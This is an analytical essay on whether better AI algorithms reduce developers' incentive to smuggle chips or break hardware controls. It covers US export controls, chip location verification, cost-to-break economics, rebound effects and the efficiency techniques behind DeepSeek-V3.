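# Algorithmic efficiency as a substitute for ungoverned AI compute

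## Chip controls and the argument from efficiency

Compute is the processing used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or in chips and the hours they run. For large models, nearly all of it comes from specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China. Some people think these restrictions matter less than they appear to, because a developer short of chips can improve its algorithms and train the same model with fewer. A stronger version of the argument is that the developer will do this instead of smuggling chips or breaking the locks that governments may one day put on them. The idea became more popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained a model comparable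 to OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million.

Training is the most familiar use of compute, and it takes more operations when the model is larger or there is more data. Experiments take compute too. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute RAND, compares them to chemistry, where a laboratory tries many mixtures and discards most of them before it settles on a formula. Running the finished model for users also takes compute. That use has grown since 2024 with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer and do better the more compute they get while answering. Their output can also serve as training data for the next model. A recipe that reduces the compute needed for the final training run therefore leaves much of the total unchanged, including the compute used in the failed runs that led to the recipe.

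Governed compute means AI chips whose sale, location or use a government limits or monitors, through licences or a mechanism in the chip. Ungoverned compute is any compute an actor can use free of those controls. Evasion means getting around the controls to obtain ungoverned compute. A Chinese company that buys chips from Huawei, the country's main AI chip designer, has ungoverned compute but has not evaded the controls.

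### US export controls since October 2022

The US Commerce Department writes and enforces the chip rules. It has revised them repeatedly, often to close a gap in the previous version. Most of the outline below, up to January 2025, follows RAND.

- October 2022: Commerce restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia brings out the H800, which stays within the limits and yet matches the performance of the restricted H100.
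- October 2023: Commerce bans the H800 as well. Nvidia can still sell China the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100 but enough memory bandwidth to be good at running models.
- December 2024: Commerce restricts high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. News of the plan had come out in July, and Chinese buyers used the months between to stockpile.
- January 2025: Commerce obliges chip factories to check their customers more carefully. Reports had shown that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies for Huawei. A broader scheme of the same month, the AI diffusion framework, covered sales worldwide; the Trump administration withdrew it that May.
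- April to December 2025: the administration halts H20 sales, lets them resume in the summer, and in December announces that it will allow the stronger H200.
- November 2026: Commerce extends its licensing to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies use remotely.

More controls may follow soon. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. None of the three is law yet. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes them. The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling China Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. (Washington still allows H200 sales to China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips.) The MATCH Act concerns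 the machines that make chips. The Chip Security Act, which deals with what happens to chips after they leave the United States, comes closest to putting the controls inside the hardware.

### Mechanisms built into the chip

An export licence binds the seller and the first buyer. Once the chip is abroad, enforcement depends on paperwork and occasional inspections, and a chip that changes hands twice is hard to follow. These difficulties have led to proposals for chips that report on themselves or limit themselves.

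A location check is the simplest of these. In ping-based verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). Its best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is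 in Malaysia or Beijing, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

Usage limits go further by preventing a chip from doing certain work. For instance, a chip might connect to only a set number of other chips, so that a buyer could run models on it but could not assemble a cluster large enough to train a leading one. A licence enforced in hardware is stricter still, because the chip would work only while it held a valid, cryptographically signed permission that expired after a certain time or amount of computing. If the chip went missing, the issuer would not renew the permission.

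Authorities can investigate when a smuggled chip stops responding to location pings, but the evader can keep using it. If the chip instead requires a hardware licence, the evader can't use it after the licence expires unless somebody breaks the lock.

As of early December 2026, US law requires none of these mechanisms, but location checking already exists as a product. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The software infers location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Converge Digest adds that it checks cryptographically whether anyone has altered the chip's firmware. The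 requirement is Nvidia's own condition for its customers, and the company has given no start date.

The Chip Security Act would turn something like it into law, though the bill is now weaker than it was when introduced. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce 180 days to make location verification compulsory on exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that this version also lets Commerce choose periodic on-site audits instead of any technical mechanism. The bill expressly does not require a kill switch or geofencing (a block on use outside a permitted area), according to the text quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill. Usage limits and hardware licences will therefore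 remain proposals even if Congress passes the bill this month.

Industry and its critics disagree about whether even the location checks are ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's technical staff told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The most careful assessment is probably CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), which judges ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, to be feasible at a "non-trivial cost". It expects such a system to make smuggling more expensive, but also argues that the system's shortcomings have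 had too little attention.

### The attacker's cheapest alternative

A determined attacker with enough money can probably defeat any lock on a chip. Designers of tamper resistance therefore ask how much the attacker would be willing to spend, which depends on what else the attacker could do with the money.

Take some invented figures. Unlocking a governed chip costs $20,000, and smugglers charge $10,000 extra for an equivalent chip with no lock on it. Nobody will unlock anything. Raising the cost of unlocking to $50,000 is wasted effort, since the attacker was never going to pay the $20,000. Now suppose customs officers get better at their work and the smugglers' premium rises to $40,000. The lock has not changed, but it has become the cheapest way in. The designer's target, then, is a cost of breaking the chip that exceeds the cost of the cheapest equally good route:

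cost of breaking > min(cost of smuggling, cost of renting abroad, cost of domestic chips, …)

Breaking a chip control involves a one-time cost to find a flaw and a further cost to apply it to each chip. If finding the flaw costs $1 million and the flaw opens 100,000 chips, the search adds only $10 per chip. A control that looks expensive for an individual to break may therefore be cheap for a state with many chips.

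Smuggling is currently the cheap way around chip controls. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, includes an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip) into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know about the trade, but even the low end is a large number of chips, and no hardware licence bound the people using them.

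The argument from efficiency adds better algorithms to the list of alternatives to defeating a chip's controls. If better algorithms are cheap to find and serve the developer as well as more chips would, an attacker has no reason to spend more than they cost on defeating the controls, so a governed chip needs very little protection. This conclusion depends on whether better algorithms are an equally good substitute for more chips.

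### How to measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a given amount of compute yields. Developers raise it by improving the model design, the training procedure or the data so that they get the same result with fewer operations. It is separate from progress in hardware, which lowers the price of each operation. RAND estimates that the hardware performance available for the same money doubles every two years.

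To put a number on an improvement, researchers ask how much more compute the old method would have needed to match the new one. The factor is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that the old method reaches a certain test score with 10²⁵ FLOP and a new one reaches it with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The compute-equivalent gain is 4. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this factor, always relative to a fixed reference method:

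- A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP and the old method has an effective compute of 10²⁵.
- A developer with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new method also has 10²⁵.
- A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP and the new method has 4 × 10²⁵.

People who say that efficiency replaces chips usually have the first two developers in mind.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. It found that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. RAND compounds an eight-month halving over twelve years, or 18 halvings, to get a 262,000-fold reduction. A figure that large is an extrapolation, because nobody has run a 2012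 method with 262,000 times the compute to see whether it would catch up.

A newer estimate is higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began with a problem of measurement: AI models outgrow each test within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a statistical model that gives every AI model one capability number, C, and every test one difficulty number, on a common scale. They then related capability to training compute, F:

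C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by adding compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Estimating k required groups of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and only three generations of Meta's LLaMA models qualified. Their average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

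The central estimate is a gain of 6 times a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. For the models with the best algorithms of their time, whatever their capability, Ho and colleagues found a gain of 9 times a year, with a range from 3 to 40. The spread comes mostly from k, which is in the exponent, so small differences in it change the result a great deal. For frontier models, the first two LLaMA generations give 5 and 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but kept it because they had no good reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate is 4 or 5 times a year, at the upper end of the 2024 study's range.

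The newer estimate counts only the compute used in the final training run, leaving out the experiments that produced the better algorithm. It also assumes that an algorithmic improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale, because the data were too limited to test alternatives.

### The argument in premises

Even the slower rate is fast enough to make the argument from efficiency attractive. At 2.8 times a year, a developer with an eighth of a rival's chips can repeat what the rival did about two years ago. Critics of export controls have drawn the conclusion that the controls backfire, by forcing Chinese companies to become more efficient; RAND reports this view and rejects it. Their complaint is about whether controls hold anyone back. The argument about evasion asks for more, since it also predicts what the developer will leave undone. It runs as follows:

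1. Scarcity directs effort to efficiency. A developer that cannot get enough chips works harder on its algorithms than it otherwise would.
2. That effort replaces evasion. Having better algorithms, the developer smuggles fewer chips and breaks fewer locks than it otherwise would.
3. The result is as good as more compute. The better algorithms give the developer what the missing chips would have given it.

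Therefore a developer short of compute has little reason to seek ungoverned compute, and the controls on a governed chip may go unbroken even if they are fairly easy to break.

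## What it means for efficiency to replace compute

Better algorithms can do the same job as more chips and still leave a developer wanting more chips. Calling one thing a "substitute" for another can mean that it does the other's job or that having it reduces demand for the other. The argument about evasion holds only if both claims are true.

Better fertiliser can do the job of land without reducing the demand for land. A harvest is the yield per hectare multiplied by the number of hectares, so a farmer who wants more wheat can buy better fertiliser or plant more land. If farmers feed only their own village, which eats a fixed amount of bread, better fertiliser means they plant less land. If they can sell any surplus abroad, better fertiliser may make poor land worth planting for the first time, and they plant more.

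### Substitutes, complements and independent goods

Economists define the terms by what happens to demand:

- Two goods are **substitutes** if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other. When train tickets get cheaper, fewer people drive.
- They are **complements** if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink.
- They are **independent** if a change in the price of one leaves demand for the other where it was, as with nails and bread.

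The same idea applies to a firm's inputs. The economists Dziewulski and Quah call inputs complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for all of them, or at least doesn't lower it. This holds when having more of any one input makes an extra unit of the others more productive. An extra hectare yields more wheat on a farm with good fertiliser, so cheaper fertiliser gives the farmer a reason to want more land.

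Much of the confusion comes from holding output fixed without noticing. If a firm makes its product from two inputs and must produce the same amount, using more of one input always means using less of the other. The claim "DeepSeek matched GPT-4 with fewer chips" fixes output at GPT-4's level, so it doesn't show what a developer does when it is free to aim higher.

Nobody sells algorithmic efficiency by the unit, so a definition of substitutes based on prices needs a small change. The practical test is how improving an actor's algorithms changes the amount it would pay for ungoverned compute. Efficiency is a substitute if that amount falls and a complement if it rises.

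### Effective compute as a product

In symbols, effective compute is

E = A × C

where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is physical compute. The idea is several years old: *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) already used it to put the growth of computing budgets and the progress of algorithms on one graph.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses a curve of performance against money invested to show what a rise in A does. The curve shifts as hardware and algorithms improve, and each shift has two effects. The investment needed for a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). The performance achieved with a given investment also rises, for the richest developers as well as the poorest (the performance effect).

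### The same gain under three goals

A hypothetical developer starts with A = 1 and C = 1, so E = 1. An efficiency project would triple A, and evasion would triple C. Either one alone gives E = 3, and both together give E = 9. In engineering terms, the two are interchangeable. Whether the developer still wants to evade after its algorithms improve depends on what it wants E for.

Suppose first that the developer has a fixed target of E = 3 for some task. A lower E is useless, and a higher E adds nothing. Before the efficiency gain, evasion is worth as much as the task. After the gain, the developer reaches 3 without evasion, so evasion is worthless and efficiency is a substitute for ungoverned compute in the full economic sense.

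Now suppose value rises with the logarithm of E, so every tripling of E adds the same value. Going from 1 to 3 adds log 3, about 1.1 in natural logarithms, and going from 3 to 9 adds another 1.1. Evasion is worth the same with or without the better algorithms, so the two are independent.

Finally, suppose value is proportional to E. This would fit a company that can sell all the AI work it can produce at a steady price. Without the efficiency gain, evasion raises E from 1 to 3 and adds 2 units of value. With the gain, evasion raises E from 3 to 9 and adds 6. The better algorithms triple each chip's value to the company, so algorithms and chips are complements.

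| What the developer wants | Evasion adds, before the efficiency gain | Evasion adds, after it | Efficiency and evasion are |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 3, no more | the whole value of the target | 0 | substitutes |
| Value rises with log E | 1.1 | 1.1 | independent |
| Value proportional to E | 2 | 6 | complements |
| E = 9, no less | 0 | the whole value of the target | complements |

A fixed target makes efficiency a substitute for evasion only if efficiency alone is enough to reach it. In the last row, the target is 9, and reaching it takes both efficiency and evasion. Evasion doesn't help a developer with the old algorithms, but it lets one with the new algorithms reach the target, so an efficiency gain can create a motive to evade where none existed. The example doesn't show where the real thresholds lie.

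In general, efficiency and compute are complements if each successive tripling of E adds more value than the last, and substitutes if each adds less, for example because value is approaching a ceiling. (For a smooth value function v(E), v′(E) + E·v″(E) is positive for complements, negative for substitutes, and zero for the logarithm.) Diminishing returns are therefore not enough to make efficiency a substitute. If value rises with the square root of E, returns diminish, but evasion still adds more after the efficiency gain (1.27) than before it (0.73).

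Capability scores tend to look like the logarithmic case. In the formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted to benchmark results, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. But developers care about what capability is worth, and some evidence suggests that its value grows faster than the score. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the prices of 152 models with their scores on an index of eight tests. A model one point higher on the index costs about 4% more. If each tripling of compute adds the same number of points, and each point adds the same percentage to the price, then each tripling adds more dollars than the one before, and efficiency and compute are complements. This evidence is weak, because the score alone explains only a tenth of the variation in prices, and most customers choose cheaper models well below the best.

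### When A is not a single number

The equation E = A × C treats efficiency as one number that applies to everything. There are two reasons to be careful with it.

Efficiency is always measured against some result. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that effective compute depends on the model and performance measure used for comparison, for instance "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss" (test loss is the error a model makes in predicting text it has not seen). A method that triples efficiency at school mathematics may improve it much less for writing software. An actor whose goal is software would then have a smaller A than the reported figure and would need more chips to make up the difference.

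The multiplier can also depend on how much compute the developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where C is the compute the old method uses. If f(C) is 3 for every C, this reduces to the simple equation. If f(C) grows with C, the gain is scale-dependent.

This can determine whether efficiency and evasion are complements or substitutes in the logarithmic case. Suppose the new method multiplies the developer's effective compute by 3 when it has one unit of chips and by 4 when it has three units. Evasion then quadruples E, from 3 to 12, whereas it only tripled E before the efficiency gain, so better algorithms make evasion more valuable to the developer. If the new method works less well at scale, and multiplies three units by only 2, evasion takes E from 3 to 6, and the two become substitutes. If value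 is instead proportional to E, they remain complements, because evasion now adds 3 units of effective compute rather than 2.

### What an attacker will pay to unlock a chip

Security engineers have a measure of how hard a system is to break that fits this problem well. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defines the "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of discovering and exploiting a vulnerability. In his example, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

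For a governed chip, the thing to compare with the cost of breaking is not the chip's price, or even everything the attacker could do with it. Some of that the attacker could do anyway. The most it will pay is the difference that unlocked chips make:

willingness to pay = value of the best plan with unlocked chips − value of the best plan without them

Both values are net of the plan's other costs. The chip resists this attacker if breaking it costs more than the difference between the two values.

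Suppose one unit of effective compute is worth $10 million, unlocking the developer's chips triples the compute it can use, and the efficiency gain is free because somebody else has published the method. If the developer only needs to reach a fixed target of E = 3, worth $30 million, it would pay up to $30 million to unlock its chips before the gain and nothing after it. If each tripling is worth $10 million, it would pay $10 million before or after the gain. If value is proportional to E, it would pay $20 million before the gain ($30 million minus $10 million) and $60 million after it ($90 million minus $30 million).

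Suppose a designer has built chips that cost $25 million to break, both before and after the new method appears. Against the developer with the fixed target, this lock is too weak until the method appears and more than strong enough afterwards. Against the developer whose value is proportional to E, it is strong enough at first but far too weak afterwards.

Giving every chip the strongest possible protection wouldn't solve this problem, because protection has drawbacks of its own. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that features such as enclosures that respond to tampering could raise false alarms and interrupt training. Even if each chip rarely raises a false alarm, a cluster of thousands can raise them often enough to be a nuisance. According to the same paper, the extra hardware and testing would probably add only a small percentage to the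 price of already expensive chips, so the main drawback of too much protection may be lost reliability.

Since one flaw can open many chips, the attacker also adds up the gain from all of them. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, make this point about software that many organisations install. In the simplest version of their model, a flaw that a thief uses on one victim after another is worth

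profit per use ÷ chance that each use exposes the flaw

With a profit of $5,000 per chip and a 1% chance of exposure each time, the flaw is worth $500,000. If better algorithms triple the profit per chip, it is worth $1.5 million. The designer could then make flaws three times as expensive to find. Raising the chance of exposure to 3% would instead bring the value back to $500,000. Better detection can therefore partly substitute for physical strength, but only if the manufacturer can repair chips it has already sold.

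### Why a route that combines with tampering sets no ceiling

Suppose the efficiency gain costs $12 million in research. Someone might still pay more than that to unlock chips, even though the research buys an equally large increase in E.

This is correct when the target is fixed. Without unlocked chips, the best plan is to do the research, which leaves $30 million − $12 million = $18 million. With unlocked chips, the best plan is to skip the research and keep $30 million. The difference is $12 million, the cost of the research, so a chip that costs $15 million to break is not worth breaking.

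With value proportional to E, the best plan without unlocked chips is again to do the research, which leaves $18 million. With unlocked chips, the best plan is also to do the research, which leaves $90 million − $12 million = $78 million, or $60 million more. If a designer relied on the $12 million ceiling and built a chip that costs $15 million to break, the attacker would pay for both the research and breaking the chip, $27 million in all, and be left with $63 million.

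The ceiling exists only if greater efficiency makes tampering unnecessary, or the reverse. A developer can also combine the two by running better algorithms on unlocked chips.

Smuggling also limits what a developer will pay to unlock a chip, even though the developer can own smuggled and unlocked chips at the same time. As long as smugglers have more to sell, the developer can buy another smuggled chip instead of unlocking one, so it will pay no more to unlock a chip than smugglers charge for one, however good the algorithms become. If smugglers can deliver only 10,000 chips and the developer wants 50,000, their price does not limit what it will pay to unlock the other 40,000. Efficiency therefore has the most effect on how much resistance a chip needs where enforcement has already made smuggled chips scarce.

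A developer can use each efficiency gain only once, and then somebody has to discover the next one. If it could instead buy another tripling for another $12 million whenever it liked, efficiency would set a ceiling in the same way, because the developer would never pay more than $12 million to triple its chips, whatever its goal. That is probably the best case for the argument from efficiency. But at the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, a further tripling takes about 13 months. So a developer that triples its compute by unlocking chips gains about a year of algorithmic progress, and it will pay up to whatever that year is worth to it.

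### The rebound argument

When farmers plant more land because their fertiliser has improved, economists call it rebound. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and others applied this "Jevons paradox" to AI after DeepSeek's releases, when many commentators expected demand for chips to fall.

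An essay by Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion as Nadella without relying on the analogy with coal. It argues that cheaper training will probably raise spending on compute, both in real terms and as a share of the economy, for two reasons. Better algorithms make large training runs more attractive, because a developer gets a better model for the same compute. They also make AI services cheaper, and customers will buy much more AI where it can replace something else, above all human labour.

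How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. When A triples, the compute cost of a given piece of AI work falls to a third. If the elasticity is ε and stays constant, customers buy 3^ε times as much work, which requires 3^ε ÷ 3 times as much physical compute:

| Elasticity | AI work bought | Physical compute needed |
|---|---|---|
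| 0 | × 1 | × 0.33 |
| 0.5 | × 1.7 | × 0.58 |
| 1 | × 3 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 9 | × 3 |

An elasticity of 0 is the fixed-target case again. An elasticity of 1 is the logarithmic case, in which greater efficiency leaves the demand for compute unchanged. Above 1, greater efficiency raises the demand for compute.

Epoch AI states the condition in terms of the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy. This is almost the same as the price elasticity of demand for AI, as long as AI is a small part of the economy. If it exceeds 1, AI is a substitute for other goods, and its share of spending rises as it gets cheaper. "Substitute" here describes the relation between AI and, say, office workers, rather than between efficiency and compute. The more easily AI replaces workers, the more likely efficiency and compute are to be complements.

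The essay's main evidence is that spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era, while algorithms improved rapidly. That rules out the idea that efficiency always reduces spending. It doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise, since investors had other reasons to put money into AI, and spending might have risen faster with worse algorithms.

### Markets where the rebound is weak

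The idea that greater efficiency raises total consumption began with energy, where the evidence now gives it little support. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, define the rebound as the share of the expected saving that people lose by using more. If a better air conditioner should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year, but its owner runs it more and saves only 9, the rebound is 10%. Total consumption rises only when the rebound exceeds 100%, and the more reliable studies of petrol, driving and household electricity in rich countries put the direct rebound at about 5 to 40%. Gillingham and colleagues add that effects on the whole economy, through growth and new inventions, are much harder to measure.

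Computing is a mixed case. Epoch AI reports that spending on computers in the United States grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, as prices collapsed. After the dot-com crash the share fell, though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI attributes this to saturation, since someone who has a smartphone gains little from a second one. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing that fit this pattern. A study of Amazon's early cloud service found an elasticity of 1.2 for 2013, while recent studies find about 0.5 to 0.94.

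For language models, the best direct test so far comes from Demirer and colleagues. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies offer the same open models at different prices, to measure how usage responded when one company's price changed. Their preferred estimate is an elasticity of 1.11, but that is for a single seller, and much of the response comes from customers switching between sellers. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, so they conclude that a full rebound is unlikely in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, likewise found demand inelastic overall, but it found signs of a Jevons effect for some very cheap and fast models, which developers began to use for many more tasks.

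These figures describe people paying to use finished models, not developers deciding how large a model to train. They also measure responses over days, whereas a firm may take a year to rebuild its work around a cheaper tool. Demirer and colleagues note that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years while usage grew enormously, and they leave open whether the long-run elasticity exceeds 1.

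*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have "no natural saturation point", because extra compute can always go into a longer chain of thought or a wider search. This is a good reason to doubt that demand will level off as it did for smartphones, but it doesn't show that efficiency gains will raise demand for compute. Value that rises with log E never saturates either, and in that case a gain in efficiency leaves demand for compute unchanged. For demand to rise, each further tripling of E has to be worth more than the last.

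Epoch AI thinks better algorithms will increase spending on compute if AI becomes able to do most human work. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on compute has room to grow a hundredfold. Epoch AI concedes that if AI stalls at roughly the level of chatbots, better algorithms will mostly make chatbots cheaper and spending will fall. AI has moved well past the chatbots of early 2025, and I think a strong rebound in spending is more likely for developers at the frontier. For cheap models used on routine tasks, the rebound may be weaker, as it is with petrol.

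The rebound looks different for a developer under export controls, which is not allowed to buy more chips when they become more valuable, as an ordinary company would. It can only offer a higher price for the few it can get, and some of those offers will go to smugglers or to people who can unlock chips. The rebound may also be smaller if the developer has to pay for the efficiency gain itself, because the money and researchers it uses to improve algorithms are not available for chips. A company that learns the method from a rival's paper doesn't have to divert those resources, so it gets the full increase in the value of an ungoverned chip.

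## How DeepSeek reduced the compute it needed

People who say that good algorithms can make up for missing chips usually cite DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia had adapted to fit the first export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the company's methods in enough detail for outsiders to estimate what each one saved. Some methods reduce the number of operations, while others let the chips perform the same operations faster or reduce the time they spend waiting.

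V3 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Like almost every language model, V3 is a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step uses earlier tokens to interpret the current one. The feed-forward step, which contains most of the parameters, handles each token separately.

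### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process every token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A larger model therefore needs more compute for each token.

A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by splitting the feed-forward step into many small networks, the experts, and using only a few at a time. In V3, 58 of the 61 layers have 256 experts each, plus a shared expert that handles every token. When a token arrives, the layer

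1. gives each of the 256 experts a score for how well it suits the token,
2. picks the eight experts with the highest scores,
3. sends the token to those eight and to the shared expert, and
4. adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may use different experts and the cluster has to keep all of them in memory.

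These models tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so the chips holding those experts are overloaded while the others sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a penalty large enough to work also makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only step 2. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount. The weights in step 4 still come from the original scores, so the balancing interferes less with what the model learns.

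### Multi-head latent attention

V3 uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to read it again for every new token. On long texts, the speed at which the chip reads memory, rather than the speed at which it calculates, often limits how fast V3 can generate text.

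With V3's dimensions, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention instead stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can recover the keys and values, and another 64 that record the token's position. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes up

(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes,

or about 70 kilobytes. DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compare this with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, that is 9 gigabytes against 66. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one such text would nearly fill it.

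Most of this saving comes when people use the model, but some comes during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes huge numbers of practice answers. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of writing those answers a critical bottleneck.

### Eight-bit training

At the time, developers usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's matrix multiplications, which make up the bulk of the computation. In theory this doubles the speed of those multiplications, though the number of operations stays the same. It also saves memory.

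The difficulty is rounding, since eight bits can represent at most 256 different values. If one number in a large group is far bigger than the rest, the scale has to expand to include it, and the small numbers round to zero. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate values and each 128 × 128 block of parameters, so that an outlier affects rounding only in its own group or block.

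When the H800 chip sums many 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total, and in a test with 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. To limit this error, DeepSeek's code moves the total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. DeepSeek also keeps the most sensitive steps, including attention and the choice of experts, at 16 or 32 bits.

DeepSeek first tried the method on two smaller models trained on about a trillion tokens. Their error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers, a difference smaller than the random variation between training runs.

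### Overlapping communication with computation

The experts in a layer are spread across 64 chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back. The H800 is poorly suited to this because Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 to comply with the export rules. DeepSeek found that communication would take about as long as computation, so without further measures the chips would be idle about half the time.

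DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, gives each chip two small batches of text at once, one moving forward through the model and the other moving back. The chip computes on one batch while the other's data travels. If computing and moving data take equally long and overlap perfectly, the work takes half the time.

DeepSeek also designed the model around the network connecting its servers. Each token can go to experts on at most four servers, and within a server it travels over faster internal links. Managing this traffic still takes up 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, which would otherwise do arithmetic. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build separate hardware for the job.

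| Technique | What it saves | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | 37 billion parameters per token instead of 671 billion |
| Latent attention | Memory, mainly when the model is in use | 70 kilobytes of cache per token; Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 |
| Eight-bit training | Time per operation, and memory | Up to half the time for the operations it covers |
| Overlap | Idle time | Up to about half the training time |

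### Where the saving came from

A common estimate of training compute multiplies the six operations by the active parameters and the number of tokens:

- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Llama took 11.5 times as much compute to train as V3, because it used 5% more tokens and has 10.9 times as many active parameters. V3 is the larger model in total, with 671 billion parameters. If it had used all of them for every token, it would have needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Llama. Sparse activation therefore explains more than the whole difference in compute.

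The formula leaves out part of the attention step. Zhao and colleagues include that part and count 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, just under 10 times as many.

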